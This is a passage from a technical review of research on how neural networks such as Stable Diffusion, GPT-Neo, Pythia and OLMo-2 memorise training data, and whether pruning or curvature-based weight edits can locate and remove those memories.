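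Mislabelled images plausibly have smaller margins, since a cat mislabelled "lorry" still has whiskers and fur, which count against that label. Baldock and colleagues found that predictions made in later layers tend to have smaller margins, with a correlation of −0.70 between prediction depth and margin in VGG16 on CIFAR-10, and that mislabelled images tend to have high prediction depths. However, they measured the correlation on test images, so applying it to mislabelled training images is an inference. Comparing clean and mislabelled images with the same margin could settle the matter. If the mislabelled ones still needed fewer removals, a difference in margins could not be the reason.

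Maini and colleagues reply in part that the damage was more specific for mislabelled images. After they removed the critical neurons for a mislabelled image, accuracy on the rest of the training set was on average 10% higher than after they removed those for a clean image. If the wrong label had depended on the same features as the other predictions, removing its neurons might have harmed those predictions more.

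But the comparison is uneven, because the search removed about three times as many neurons for each clean image. Removing more neurons usually does more damage, whatever they store. Comparing accuracy after removing the same number of neurons for each kind of image would be more informative.

An average over the training set can also hide damage to other memorised images. If removing five neurons destroyed the memory of 100 other wrong labels, accuracy over 50,000 images would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. Such damage is plausible because mislabelled images must share neurons.

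Disabling a few neurons can stop a network from giving one image its wrong label, and this harms average accuracy less than changing a correct prediction does. This is evidence that the neurons are necessary for the memorised label and somewhat specific to it, but the experiment did not test whether they are sufficient to produce it or whether they are all the neurons involved. The neuron counts also come from mislabelled images, so they may not apply to rare images with correct labels. Maini and colleagues still saw the result as a reason to try to direct memorisation to chosen neurons during training, using a method they call example-tied dropout.

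### Memorised pictures in an image generator

Label-flipping does not work for models that generate images, which have no labels to flip. *Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) introduced another way to search for neurons, called NeMo, and applied it to Stable Diffusion v1.4, an early version of a public text-to-image model. Such a model starts with random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a written prompt. Different starting noise normally gives different pictures, but with a memorised prompt the model produces nearly the same training picture every time.

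The researchers looked for neurons in the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture. These layers turn the prompt into keys, which help determine how strongly each part of the picture responds to each word, and values, which carry the content that the layer passes on. When the researchers blocked different parts of the model, blocking the value layers in its first half and middle affected memorisation most. Blocking the key layers also affected memorisation, but often made the picture match the prompt less closely. Disabling neurons in the convolutional layers did not stop the copying.

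NeMo needs a quick measure of memorisation because generating full pictures after every change would be slow. At the first step of generation, the model predicts the noise in its starting image. Hintersdorf and colleagues subtracted the starting noise from this prediction for ten different starting images, then compared the results using a standard measure of image similarity that runs from −1 to 1. High similarity means the model is moving towards the same picture whatever the starting noise. They treated a prompt as memorised if its most similar pair of results scored above 0.428, one standard deviation above the average for 50,000 ordinary prompts.

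The method then selects neurons in two stages. In the first, it looks for neurons that respond unusually strongly or weakly to the memorised prompt, using

z = (a − μ) / σ

where a is the neuron's average absolute activation over the words of the prompt, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation for ordinary prompts. For example, a neuron with an activation of 0.5, a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has a z of 6. NeMo disables every neuron whose z is more than 5 from zero. If the similarity score is still too high, it lowers the cut-off by 0.25 and tries again. It also adds the most active neurons in each layer, since a neuron whose activation always varies a lot may never have a high z.

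This first selection includes many neurons that have nothing to do with the memory. In the second stage, NeMo switches the candidates back on, first by layer and then one neuron at a time. It leaves a neuron on if the similarity score stays below the threshold, so the neurons that remain disabled are those it could not restore without bringing the memory back. For pictures that the model copied exactly, this stage reduced the median number of neurons from 26.5 to 4.

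Hintersdorf and colleagues tested 500 memorised prompts. Some produced exact copies (verbatim memorisation), and others reproduced a picture's general layout with small variations (template memorisation). Two-thirds of the verbatim pictures each depended on five or fewer neurons, including 28 that depended on a single neuron. Template pictures depended on a median of 21 neurons, and about a third depended on 50 or more.

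Disabling the selected neurons reduced the median similarity between the generated pictures and the training pictures the model had reproduced verbatim from 0.83 to 0.09, on a scale designed to detect copies. Disabling the same number of random neurons in the same layers reduced it only to 0.80. The new pictures still matched their prompts about as well as before, and disabling up to 750 of the selected neurons at once did not noticeably reduce picture quality for ordinary prompts. The comparison with random neurons makes this stronger evidence of specificity than the average accuracy of a damaged classifier.

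However, the neurons probably do not contain the pictures. A value neuron outputs one number for each word or word-piece in the prompt, which is far too little to describe a photograph in detail. Hintersdorf and colleagues say that these neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the model carry it out. Some of the neurons also triggered copying for more than one prompt. Two neurons in the first value layer, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the verbatim prompts.

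If a picture's details remain elsewhere in the model, a different input might still reproduce it, and later researchers did recover memorised pictures from pruned models this way. The counts are also specific to an older model. Hintersdorf and colleagues could not test the method on Stable Diffusion v2 or DeepFloyd, whose training data contained fewer duplicates, because they could not find properly memorised prompts in either.

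### Memorised text in language models

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, looked for memorised text in GPT-Neo 125M, a small language model. They gave it the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 50. It did so exactly for 442 passages. They compared these with 12,422 passages for which it got at most the first 10 of those 50 tokens right.

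Stoehr and colleagues first compared the gradients for memorised passages with those for other passages. The gradients for memorised passages were more concentrated in the model's lower layers, nearest the input, and the gradients for other passages in the higher layers. But many layers and components were involved, and the researchers describe memorisation as spread across the model.

To test whether the weights with large gradients mattered, they trained the model to forget memorised passages by minimising

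−(loss on a memorised passage) + (change in the model's predictions on other passages)

They updated only the 0.1% of weights (about 125,000) with the largest gradients for this objective. After ten training steps, the model had forgotten more of the memorised passages than when they updated all the weights, and its output on the other passages had changed less. Updating a random 0.1% did not work. The selected weights are clearly a good place to intervene, but they may not have stored the passages, because training can give a weight a new value that blocks a memory held elsewhere.

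Head 2 in layer 1 of GPT-Neo stood out in several of Stoehr and colleagues' analyses. It is an attention head, a part of the model that selects information from earlier tokens, and it attended most to rare ones. Its attention to a token had a correlation of −0.97 with how common the token was. Rare tokens can be important for recall. In one passage, replacing the word "email" with a random token about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt reduced the number of correct tokens by 45 out of 50. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a passage's rare words as a signature to look up the rest. In that case, the head would help to find the memory without containing it, much like the value neurons in Stable Diffusion.

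Eichin and colleagues studied how such memories form during training. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published their training data and many intermediate versions, and examined models with between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Their method divides the change in a sequence's loss at each training step into contributions from different sources, such as the sequence itself, the other training data, and weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. Each contribution is

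change in loss = −‖Φ‖ × ‖u‖ × cos(Φ, u)

Here ‖Φ‖ is the sensitivity of the sequence's loss to changes in the weights, and ‖u‖ is the size of the update from the source in question. The alignment of Φ and u, cos(Φ, u), is positive if the update lowers the loss and negative if it raises it. With a sensitivity of 2 and an update of size 0.1, an alignment of 0.3 would lower the loss by 0.06, while an alignment of −0.1 would raise it by 0.02, so the model would forget the sequence slightly.

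For each model, Eichin and colleagues compared 64 memorised sequences with 64 others that the model could not reproduce. They split each group into sequences that appeared more than five times in the training data and those that appeared five times or fewer. Repeating the full training run would take too much compute, so they took saved versions of each model and simulated one update with the sequences added to the data. The table gives results for the 1-billion-parameter model.

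| Sequences | Alignment with updates from the same sequence | Alignment with updates from other training data |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised, more than five occurrences | 0.3 to 0.4 | Increasingly negative |
| Memorised, up to five occurrences | About 0.25 | Near zero |
| Not memorised | About 0.18 | Near zero |

Updates from a memorised sequence were better aligned with its own loss, so the model learned more of the sequence from each occurrence. The rest of the training data interfered more with the often-repeated sequences and kept undoing what the model had learned, which may explain why the model needed to see them many times. The rare sequences seem to depend on weight changes that other data mostly doesn't affect, so a few occurrences were enough.

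The sequences were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, where they also aligned most closely with their own updates. Some regions stood out, but the influences were spread across the model. Eichin and colleagues consider this consistent with the view that verbatim memorisation is distributed.

They then tested whether the weights with the most influence on memorisation were necessary for it. They added up each weight's influence on all 64 memorised sequences, ranked the weights, and set the highest-ranked ones to zero. In the first attempt, the ranking strongly favoured the input embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers. Removing those weights damaged the model's general performance as much as its recall of the memorised sequences, so influence alone was not a reliable way to find weights specific to memorisation.

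Leaving out the embeddings gave much better results. In the 1-billion-parameter model, removing 0.02% of the remaining weights, chosen using influences from the first 2,000 training steps, stopped the model from reproducing almost all the sequences. With influences from later in training, removing 0.002% was enough, or at most about 20,000 weights. At the smaller settings, the loss on sequences that the model had not memorised rose by less than 0.1. Each model tested up to 2.8 billion parameters had a similarly effective setting.

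This shows that verbatim recall can depend on very few weights, although under the 32-token test a sequence counts as forgotten if even one token changes. Eichin and colleagues also say that the effects on other predictions and on robustness remain unclear, so we don't know whether a different prompt would recover the text.

The selected weights also served all 64 sequences at once, unlike a few neurons that hold one particular example. Most of these weights were in attention layers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, disabling a single attention head in the first layer left only 6 of the 64 sequences reproducible and raised the loss on the non-memorised sequences by about 0.25. A head that so many unrelated passages depend on is more likely to be part of a shared process for recalling text than the place where the model stores each passage. The same search found no single head with this effect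 in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, and Eichin and colleagues suggest that larger models may have several copies of the mechanism.

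## The case that memorised data can be separated by direction in weight space

Maini, Hintersdorf, Eichin and their respective colleagues all searched for memorised data by removing whole neurons or individual weights. These units are convenient to remove, but a network may not store memorised data in them. The data can affect every weight in a matrix and still be easy to remove if it lies along directions in weight space that can be separated from the rest.

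Suppose a small matrix W has to store two pairs, each made up of a key (the input) and a value (the output that W should give for that key):

k₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1) and v₁ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1)

k₂ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1) and v₂ = ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

All four vectors have length 1, and the keys are orthogonal (at right angles), so k₁ · k₂ = 0. The outer product v₁k₁ᵀ is a 4-by-4 matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number in v₁ times the j-th number in k₁. Multiplying this matrix by k₁ gives v₁, and multiplying it by k₂ gives zero. To store both pairs, add their outer products:

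W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

The rows of W are (½, 0, ½, 0), (0, ½, 0, ½), (−½, 0, −½, 0) and (0, −½, 0, −½). Each pair contributes either ¼ or −¼ to every one of the 16 weights, and the two contributions cancel where W has a zero. Setting the top-left weight to zero therefore damages both pairs, halving the first number in each output. But although the first pair affects every weight, it lies along a single direction in weight space, and subtracting v₁k₁ᵀ from W removes it exactly. The new matrix gives zero for k₁ and still gives v₂ for k₂.

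The removal is exact because the keys are orthogonal, which the inputs to a real network rarely are. Suppose instead that the two keys have a cosine similarity of 0.3, and that training has found a matrix M that gives the right value for each. One way to remove the first memory is to project out its key, which means deleting the part of every input that points along k₁. The second key then becomes k₂ − 0.3k₁, and the output is

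M(k₂ − 0.3k₁) = v₂ − 0.3v₁

The first memory is gone, but the second output has changed as well. Someone who knew both keys could avoid this by subtracting v₁dᵀ from M, where d = (k₁ − 0.3k₂)/0.91. This d has a dot product of 1 with k₁ and 0 with k₂, so the subtraction affects only the first pair. Removing one memory without changing the others therefore requires knowing which ones it overlaps with. It also requires that no key is a linear combination of the others, which is impossible if the matrix has four inputs and more than four keys.

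### Storing more memories than there are dimensions

Networks can store more items than they have neurons through superposition, in which each item has a pattern across many neurons and the patterns overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks store memorised examples in the same way in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*. A language model could recognise memorised passages with fewer neurons by using overlapping patterns than by using one neuron for each passage. Since only one passage occurs at a time, the patterns can overlap without interfering much.

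Henighan and colleagues trained a network to compress a list of 10,000 numbers, about ten of them non-zero, into m hidden numbers and then reconstruct the list:

h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the input, h is its compressed form and b is a list of learned constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the network cancel small unwanted responses caused by overlap.

With m = 2, each compressed example is a point on a flat surface and easy to plot. When the researchers trained the network on a small number of examples, T, the weights for the 10,000 separate features looked like a disorderly scatter. But the compressed training examples lay at the corners of a regular polygon with T sides. The researchers also calculated how much of the hidden space each example had to itself, using

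D = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

where hᵢ is the compressed example and ĥᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1. For the polygons, D came to m/T, so five examples in two dimensions had two-fifths of a dimension each.

With large training sets, the network represented five of the general features as a pentagon and mostly left out the rest, instead of giving each example its own place. At intermediate sizes the arrangement was messy, and the error on new examples rose before falling again. Two outside researchers, Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn, replicated the main pattern, although Jermyn's networks switched to general features only with larger training sets. Jermyn also trained a network on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The repeated example replaced one of the five general features, so a memorised example and general features can share the same small space.

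In a space this crowded, one memory cannot be removed without affecting the others. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon have a cosine similarity of 0.31, and projecting out one corner leaves the other four on a single line. A larger network has far more room. In 4,096 dimensions, a common width for a language model, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Projecting out 100 random directions would remove on average only 100/4,096, or 2.4%, of the squared length of an unrelated direction. A large network could therefore keep many memories nearly separate, but similar texts probably produce similar activations, so their memories would overlap more than random directions do. Henighan and colleagues describe their work as very preliminary and leave open whether real models behave like their small ones.

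### How much information a weight can hold

Storing a memory also takes a minimum number of weights, which researchers can estimate by measuring how much information a model holds. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained language models on invented biographies with details such as each person's birth date, university and employer, then calculated the fewest bits a model would need to recall these facts as accurately as it did. The models stored about 2 bits per weight if each fact appeared 1,000 times during training and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. Reducing the precision of each weight to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but reducing it to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per weight.

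Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used sequences of random tokens instead. These have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, which makes 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits of information. If a model gives a sequence the probability p, then a compression program that uses the model's predictions needs −log₂ p bits to encode it. The number of bits memorised is the saving:

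memorised bits = 704 − (−log₂ p)

A model that gave a sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁴ would have memorised 600 of its 704 bits. As Morris and colleagues added more sequences, the total number of memorised bits rose until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

These figures may be too low. Morris and colleagues call theirs a lower bound, because training may not find the best weights. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) argues that earlier studies used too little tuning and computation to reach the models' full capacity. It finds that the number of facts a transformer (the standard design for language models) can store grows exponentially with its dimension.

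Even so, capacity limits how few weights can store a memory. At 3.6 bits per weight, a random 704-bit sequence takes up the capacity of about 196 weights. Better training might increase the bits stored per weight, but a 16-bit weight cannot hold more than 16 bits, so the sequence would need at least 44 weights. Eichin and colleagues suppressed 64 passages by removing at most about 20,000 weights. Even if every token in the 32-token continuations were chosen at random from 50,000 possibilities, the passages would contain about 32,000 bits. At 3.6 bits each, 20,000 weights could hold 72,000 bits, enough to store all the passages, but the calculation does not show that they did.

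A model's capacity does not determine where it stores data. Transformers alternate attention layers with MLP layers, which process the activations for each token separately. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with no MLP layers still stored close to 2 bits per weight.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) varied where memorised data was stored and found that attention and MLP layers could hold the same kind of information, though MLP layers held more. A LoRA adapter is a small set of new weights that developers train while the original model stays frozen. It adds a few outer products to each matrix it modifies. The researchers trained adapters with about 37,000 weights to memorise random sequences. The adapters stored 2.03 bits per weight in the attention layers, 3.06 in the MLP layers and 2.99 when spread over both.

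The smallest adapter added only one outer product to each matrix. It stored 2.39 bits per weight in about 12,000 weights, enough for about 40 complete sequences. The model had fewer matrices than that, so a single direction in a matrix can evidently help to store several memorised sequences.

### Ranking directions by curvature

In the 4-by-4 example, we could subtract a memory because we knew its key and value. Nobody has a list of the keys and values stored in a trained language model. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire therefore worked with directions in a weight matrix instead of individual memories. They ranked the directions by how much the model's average loss depends on them, then removed those that mattered least.

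Directions in weight space can be separated by the curvature of the loss. Near the end of training, the slope of the loss is close to zero, so a small change of size ε along a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about ½cε². Even a small change along a high-curvature direction therefore does noticeable harm, while the weights can change along a low-curvature, or flat, direction with little effect on the average loss.

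It is impractical to compute the curvature in full. A matrix with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs has 44 million weights, and a table of the curvature for every pair of weights would have about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries. Merullo and colleagues used an existing approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). For each token, let a be the activations entering the matrix and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's outputs. The gradient for the weights is the outer product gaᵀ, so each training example changes the weights by patterns like those in the small example. K-FAC averages the two sides separately:

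A = average of aaᵀ, G = average of ggᵀ, curvature ≈ G ⊗ A

The symbol ⊗ stands for multiplying every entry of G by every entry of A. For the matrix above, G and A together have only 137 million entries.

Let pᵢ be an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λᵢ, and qⱼ an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μⱼ. The outer product pᵢqⱼᵀ is then a direction in weight space, and its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ. The whole weight matrix is a sum of these components:

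W = Σ Cᵢⱼ pᵢqⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = pᵢᵀWqⱼ

To edit the matrix, Merullo and colleagues sorted the components by curvature and kept the highest until they reached a chosen share of the total. They set Cᵢⱼ to zero for the rest.

Suppose G has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and A has eigenvalues 3 and 1. The four components then have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. Keeping at least 60% of the curvature requires only the first component, while keeping at least 75% requires the first two. In the 60% case, the edit discards three of the four components, so memorised data can be "localised" in a part that makes up most of the matrix.

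To estimate A and G, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens from the training data through OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. They calculated the gradients using outputs sampled from the model, so this step needed no labels for which texts were memorised. But they used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit and how much to remove. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they edited two of the matrices in the MLPs of layers 23, 24 and 25, out of 32, and kept 60% of the curvature.

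### Why memories look sharp alone and flat together

Earlier research had found that memorised examples have high curvature, while Merullo and colleagues removed memories by deleting directions with low curvature. These findings are compatible because the earlier studies measured the loss on one example at a time, whereas Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over many examples. Exact recall is fragile, so a small change to the relevant weights can greatly increase the loss on a memorised example. Most other examples do not use those weights, so the average curvature in those directions is low.

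In a set of 1,000 training examples, one direction in weight space might support a general skill and have a curvature of 1 for every example, while another supports a single memory and has a curvature of 100 for that example and 0 for the other 999. The second direction is 100 times as sharp as the first on the memorised example, but its average curvature over all the examples is only 0.1, a tenth of the first direction's. Averaging dilutes the curvature of individual memories. Merullo and colleagues describe it as largely cancelling out, but the contributions that K-FAC averages are never negative in any direction, so they cannot cancel.

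This explanation also predicts that the method will miss memorised text that is repeated often in the training data. If 20 of the 1,000 examples were copies of the same memorised text, the average curvature of its direction would be 2, higher than that of the general skill. The edited 7-billion-parameter model still correctly continued the opening of the United States Constitution, which must appear many times in its training data. This result fits the prediction, but one passage is only weak evidence.

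*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) studies the question in a simplified linear model. Part of each input is a "barcode" that carries no information about the population as a whole but may correlate with errors in the labels. The model can then fit the errors through the barcode and the real pattern through the rest of the input. This separation is built into the data, and real text may not divide so neatly.

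Merullo and colleagues found that memorised passages and ordinary text activated both the flattest and the sharpest directions in OLMo-2, but to different degrees. At layer 22, activations from memorised passages were on average 23% stronger than those from ordinary text along the flattest half of the directions. Along the sharpest tenth, activations from ordinary text were 26% stronger.

### What happened when researchers removed the flat directions

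Merullo and colleagues tested the edit on training passages that the model could continue exactly for 48 tokens after a 64-token prompt, and on famous historical quotations, for which the model had to supply the last eight tokens. They chose the edit's settings using other training passages of the same kind and no quotations.

They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that uses a set of memorised passages to learn which individual weights to switch off. They also tried singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into outer products ranked by size and uses no data. The last column of the table shows perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

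| Model | Method | Training passages still recited exactly | Quotations still recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| | BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| | Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| | SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| 1 billion parameters | None | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| | BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |
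| | Curvature edit | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
| | SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |

The quotations are the most informative test. BalancedSubnet suppressed passages like those it had trained on but left most of the quotations intact. The curvature edit suppressed most of both, which suggests that many memorised texts depend on the same broad class of directions. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* claims that large collections of memories share a region of the curvature ranking, whether or not they sit in a particular layer.

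In the larger model, SVD did about as well as the curvature edit without using any information about the loss, so the experiment is better evidence for removing directions than for choosing them by curvature. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in the smaller model, where 28% of the quotations survived it, compared with 40% for SVD.

All of these methods had side effects. The curvature edit raised the larger model's perplexity by 20% and changed the order of its most likely next tokens more than BalancedSubnet did. After BalancedSubnet, however, the model often produced nonsense on memorised passages, such as one word repeated over and over.

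The edit did not remove all the memorised text. When the researchers changed the position of the prompts, the average length of text that the edited model reproduced rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have removed memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

The separation was cleaner in an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on ImageNet and gave 10% of the images random labels. They then edited the MLPs in the first and last of its 12 layers, keeping 75% of the curvature.

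| | Before the edit | Curvature edit | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled images given their wrong label | 81.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Mislabelled images given their true label | 10.5% | 66.5% | 58.9% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% | 67.8% |

After the edit, the network gave most of the mislabelled images their true labels. It had therefore kept the knowledge needed to recognise them, and the wrong labels must have depended largely on the directions that the edit removed. Accuracy on new images also improved, but stayed below the 77.2% reached by a similar network trained without wrong labels.

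But mislabelled images are an easy case. The experiment did not test whether the edit also removed memories of rare, correctly labelled images, which Feldman expects a model to need.

### The loss of arithmetic and facts

Tests of other abilities suggest that the edit removes some useful knowledge. Merullo and colleagues tested the edited 7-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tasks. It kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with a text containing the answer. It kept only 74–86% when it had to recall the facts itself, and 66–74% on the main mathematics tests. The next table gives some individual scores.

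| Task | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| TriviaQA, with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |

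In one word problem about the total number of sheep in three cities, the edited model reasoned exactly as the original had and correctly worked out that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its score on university-level mathematics questions also fell, from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions hardly changed.

Accuracy on the most common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on the rarest, such as the chief executive of a company, fell by 78% relative to the original model. We would expect this if the method removes whatever the model rarely uses on its training data, whether or not it is memorised text.

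Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of arithmetic. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate the answers using precise directions that few other tasks need. Their results are consistent with both explanations, because either would produce low average curvature. Estimating the curvature from text with many more calculations could help distinguish them. General directions for arithmetic should then rise in the ranking and survive the edit, while a direction that served only one memorised sum should rise much less.

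BalancedSubnet removed nearly as many of the training passages but did much less damage to arithmetic and factual recall. Suppressing those passages therefore doesn't require losing arithmetic. The arithmetic loss seems to come from removing rarely used directions in bulk. However, BalancedSubnet left most of the quotations in place, so it may have done less damage partly because it removed less.

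The edit also cannot target one particular text, because the ranking shows how widely the training data uses a direction but not which memories depend on it. Removing a single passage this way would require a finer division of the weights, which is one aim of research on parameter decomposition. Goodfire describes the current edits as "heavy-handed" and suggests that developers might retrain useful abilities such as arithmetic afterwards.

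### Filtering memorised pictures out of an image generator

Researchers have also separated memorised pictures by direction in LoRA adapters, using the original model as a point of comparison. People who customise image generators often share these adapters online without the pictures they trained them on. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, developed a way to remove memorised pictures from an adapter using only its weights and those of the original model.

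Their method, Base-Anchored Filtering, uses SVD to split the adapter's changes to each matrix into outer products. Each outer product has an input direction and an output direction. The method checks how far these lie within the K strongest input and output directions of the original matrix. The score is

score = (share of the output direction inside) × (share of the input direction inside)

where each share is a fraction of the direction's squared length. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, a random outer product would score K²/(mn) on average, and the strictest version of the filter removes everything below that. If the matrix is 1,000 by 1,000 and K is 600, the cut-off is 0.36. An outer product with shares of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72 and stays, while one with shares of 0.5 and 0.4 scores 0.2 and goes.

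The filter rests on the assumption that a new style or subject mostly reuses directions that are already important in the original model, while copying a particular picture requires unusual ones. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained adapters on data that included 50 pictures repeated 50 times each, then split each adapter into its high-scoring and low-scoring outer products. With only the high-scoring part, the generator copied the repeated pictures no more than the original model did, and image quality held up. With only the low-scoring part, it still copied them, and quality fell. The low-scoring directions were therefore necessary for the copying and, when added to the original model, largely sufficient for it, and few other localisation experiments have tested both properties.

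Some resemblance to the repeated pictures remained after filtering. Yu and colleagues measured similarity with a score designed to detect copies, and they treat values around 0.5 as a sign that copying is unlikely. For celebrity portraits in Stable Diffusion v1.5, the strict filter reduced similarity from 0.93 to 0.44. In SDXL, a larger model, similarity fell only from 0.84 to 0.67. For Pokémon pictures, the two models' scores after filtering were closer, at 0.54 and 0.60.

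The researchers also filtered 20 public adapters trained to produce copyrighted characters, celebrities and distinctive styles. Ten people compared the results with those of four other methods and rated the filter best at suppressing the protected character in all 20 cases. However, such an adapter is often meant to teach the model that character. Without the training pictures, nobody could check whether the filter had removed copies of particular images or weakened what the adapter had learned about the character. The filter also doesn't remove pictures that the original model memorised, because it changes only the adapter and uses the original model's strongest directions to decide what to keep.

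## The case that memorised data is spread across the network

Removing a few neurons can stop an image generator from copying a training picture when it receives the original prompt. If those neurons held the only copy of the picture, no other input should bring it back. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Stable Diffusion and recovered most of the pictures with other inputs. All five researchers who introduced NeMo, the method for finding such neurons, worked on the new study and now argue that the model's memory of a picture is not local.

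### Recovering pictures after pruning

Kowalczuk and colleagues used 500 prompts that Stable Diffusion v1.4 had memorised. Of these, 112 produced near-exact copies of a training picture, and the other 388 reproduced only part of one. The researchers pruned the model with two methods, NeMo and Wanda. NeMo removes neurons in the cross-attention value layers. Wanda removes individual weights in the MLP layers, scoring each one by its size multiplied by the strength of the activations that reach it. With Wanda, they removed the 1% of weights that scored highest on the memorised prompts.

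They then searched for other inputs that would still produce each picture. The model turns a prompt into a text embedding, a list of 59,136 numbers that guides generation. The search, called DoRI (Discovery of Retained Images), starts from the original prompt's embedding and repeatedly adjusts it:

new embedding = old embedding − η × (gradient of the loss on the memorised picture)

η sets the step size, and the loss measures how badly the pruned model predicts noise the researchers added to the memorised picture. Each step uses fresh noise, so the final embedding should work whatever noise the model starts from when generating an image. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The embedding need not match any words a user could type.

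A picture counted as reproducible if at least one of ten attempts scored above 0.7 on the copy-detection scale used in the original NeMo experiments. The figures for memorised pictures cover only those the model had copied almost exactly.

| Model | Pictures | Pruning | Reproducible from the original prompt | Reproducible after 50 search steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Memorised | NeMo | 20% | 99% |
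| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Memorised | Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Not memorised | None | 0% | 2% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0 | Memorised | NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0 | Memorised | Wanda | 0% | 53% |

The results for version 2.0 come from only 32 pictures, but they show that the problem is not confined to one model.

After NeMo, a single search step recovered 73% of the pictures. Wanda was more effective, with 49% recovered after 25 steps. The evidence is weaker for partly memorised pictures. After NeMo, the search reproduced the main subject of 35% of them, compared with 7% of non-memorised pictures.

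Heavier pruning helped only when it also made the model generate worse pictures. Kowalczuk and colleagues applied NeMo five times, each time removing the neurons behind the newly found embeddings, but the search still recovered 99% of the pictures. When they increased Wanda's pruning from 1% to 10% of the weights, the search recovered only 1%. But the model's FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, rose from 16.9 to 37.3. Pictures of subjects related to the memorised ones also became worse and matched their prompts less closely.

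### Could the search itself supply the picture?

One objection is that the search may write the picture into the embedding instead of finding it in the model. Stable Diffusion compresses each picture to 16,384 numbers, and the embedding has more than three times as many. Kowalczuk and colleagues confirmed that a long enough search can do this. With 1,000 steps, they made the model reproduce all 100 ordinary photographs they tried, none of which it had memorised.

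They reply that memorised pictures take far less searching. The search reproduced 2% of non-memorised pictures after 50 steps, 8% after 100 and 25% after 150, and it needed more than 500 to copy them reliably. They also limited the overall size of the embedding. Under the tightest limit, non-memorised pictures took 10,000 steps, while the search still reproduced memorised ones within 50.

This large gap is good evidence that the pruned models still held information about the memorised pictures. It doesn't show how much they held, since the embedding might supply some details and the weights the rest. The researchers chose the limit of 50 steps because it separated the two groups, so the exact percentages depend partly on that choice.

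### Several routes to the same picture

Kowalczuk and colleagues then looked for signs that a memory has a fixed location in the model's inputs, activations or weights. They began with the inputs, searching 100 times for an embedding that triggers a single memorised picture, each time starting from a random embedding. All 100 searches succeeded. The final embeddings were further apart than the starting ones, so the inputs that trigger the picture do not cluster around its original prompt.

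Next, they compared the activations that these 100 embeddings produced at the first generation step from the same starting noise. The activations differed about as much as those produced by 100 prompts for different memorised pictures. In the layers that Wanda prunes, the differences were slightly smaller but still substantial.

For the weights, they ran each pruning method on the 100 embeddings and measured how far its selections agreed:

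agreement = (weights selected for both embeddings) / (weights selected for either)

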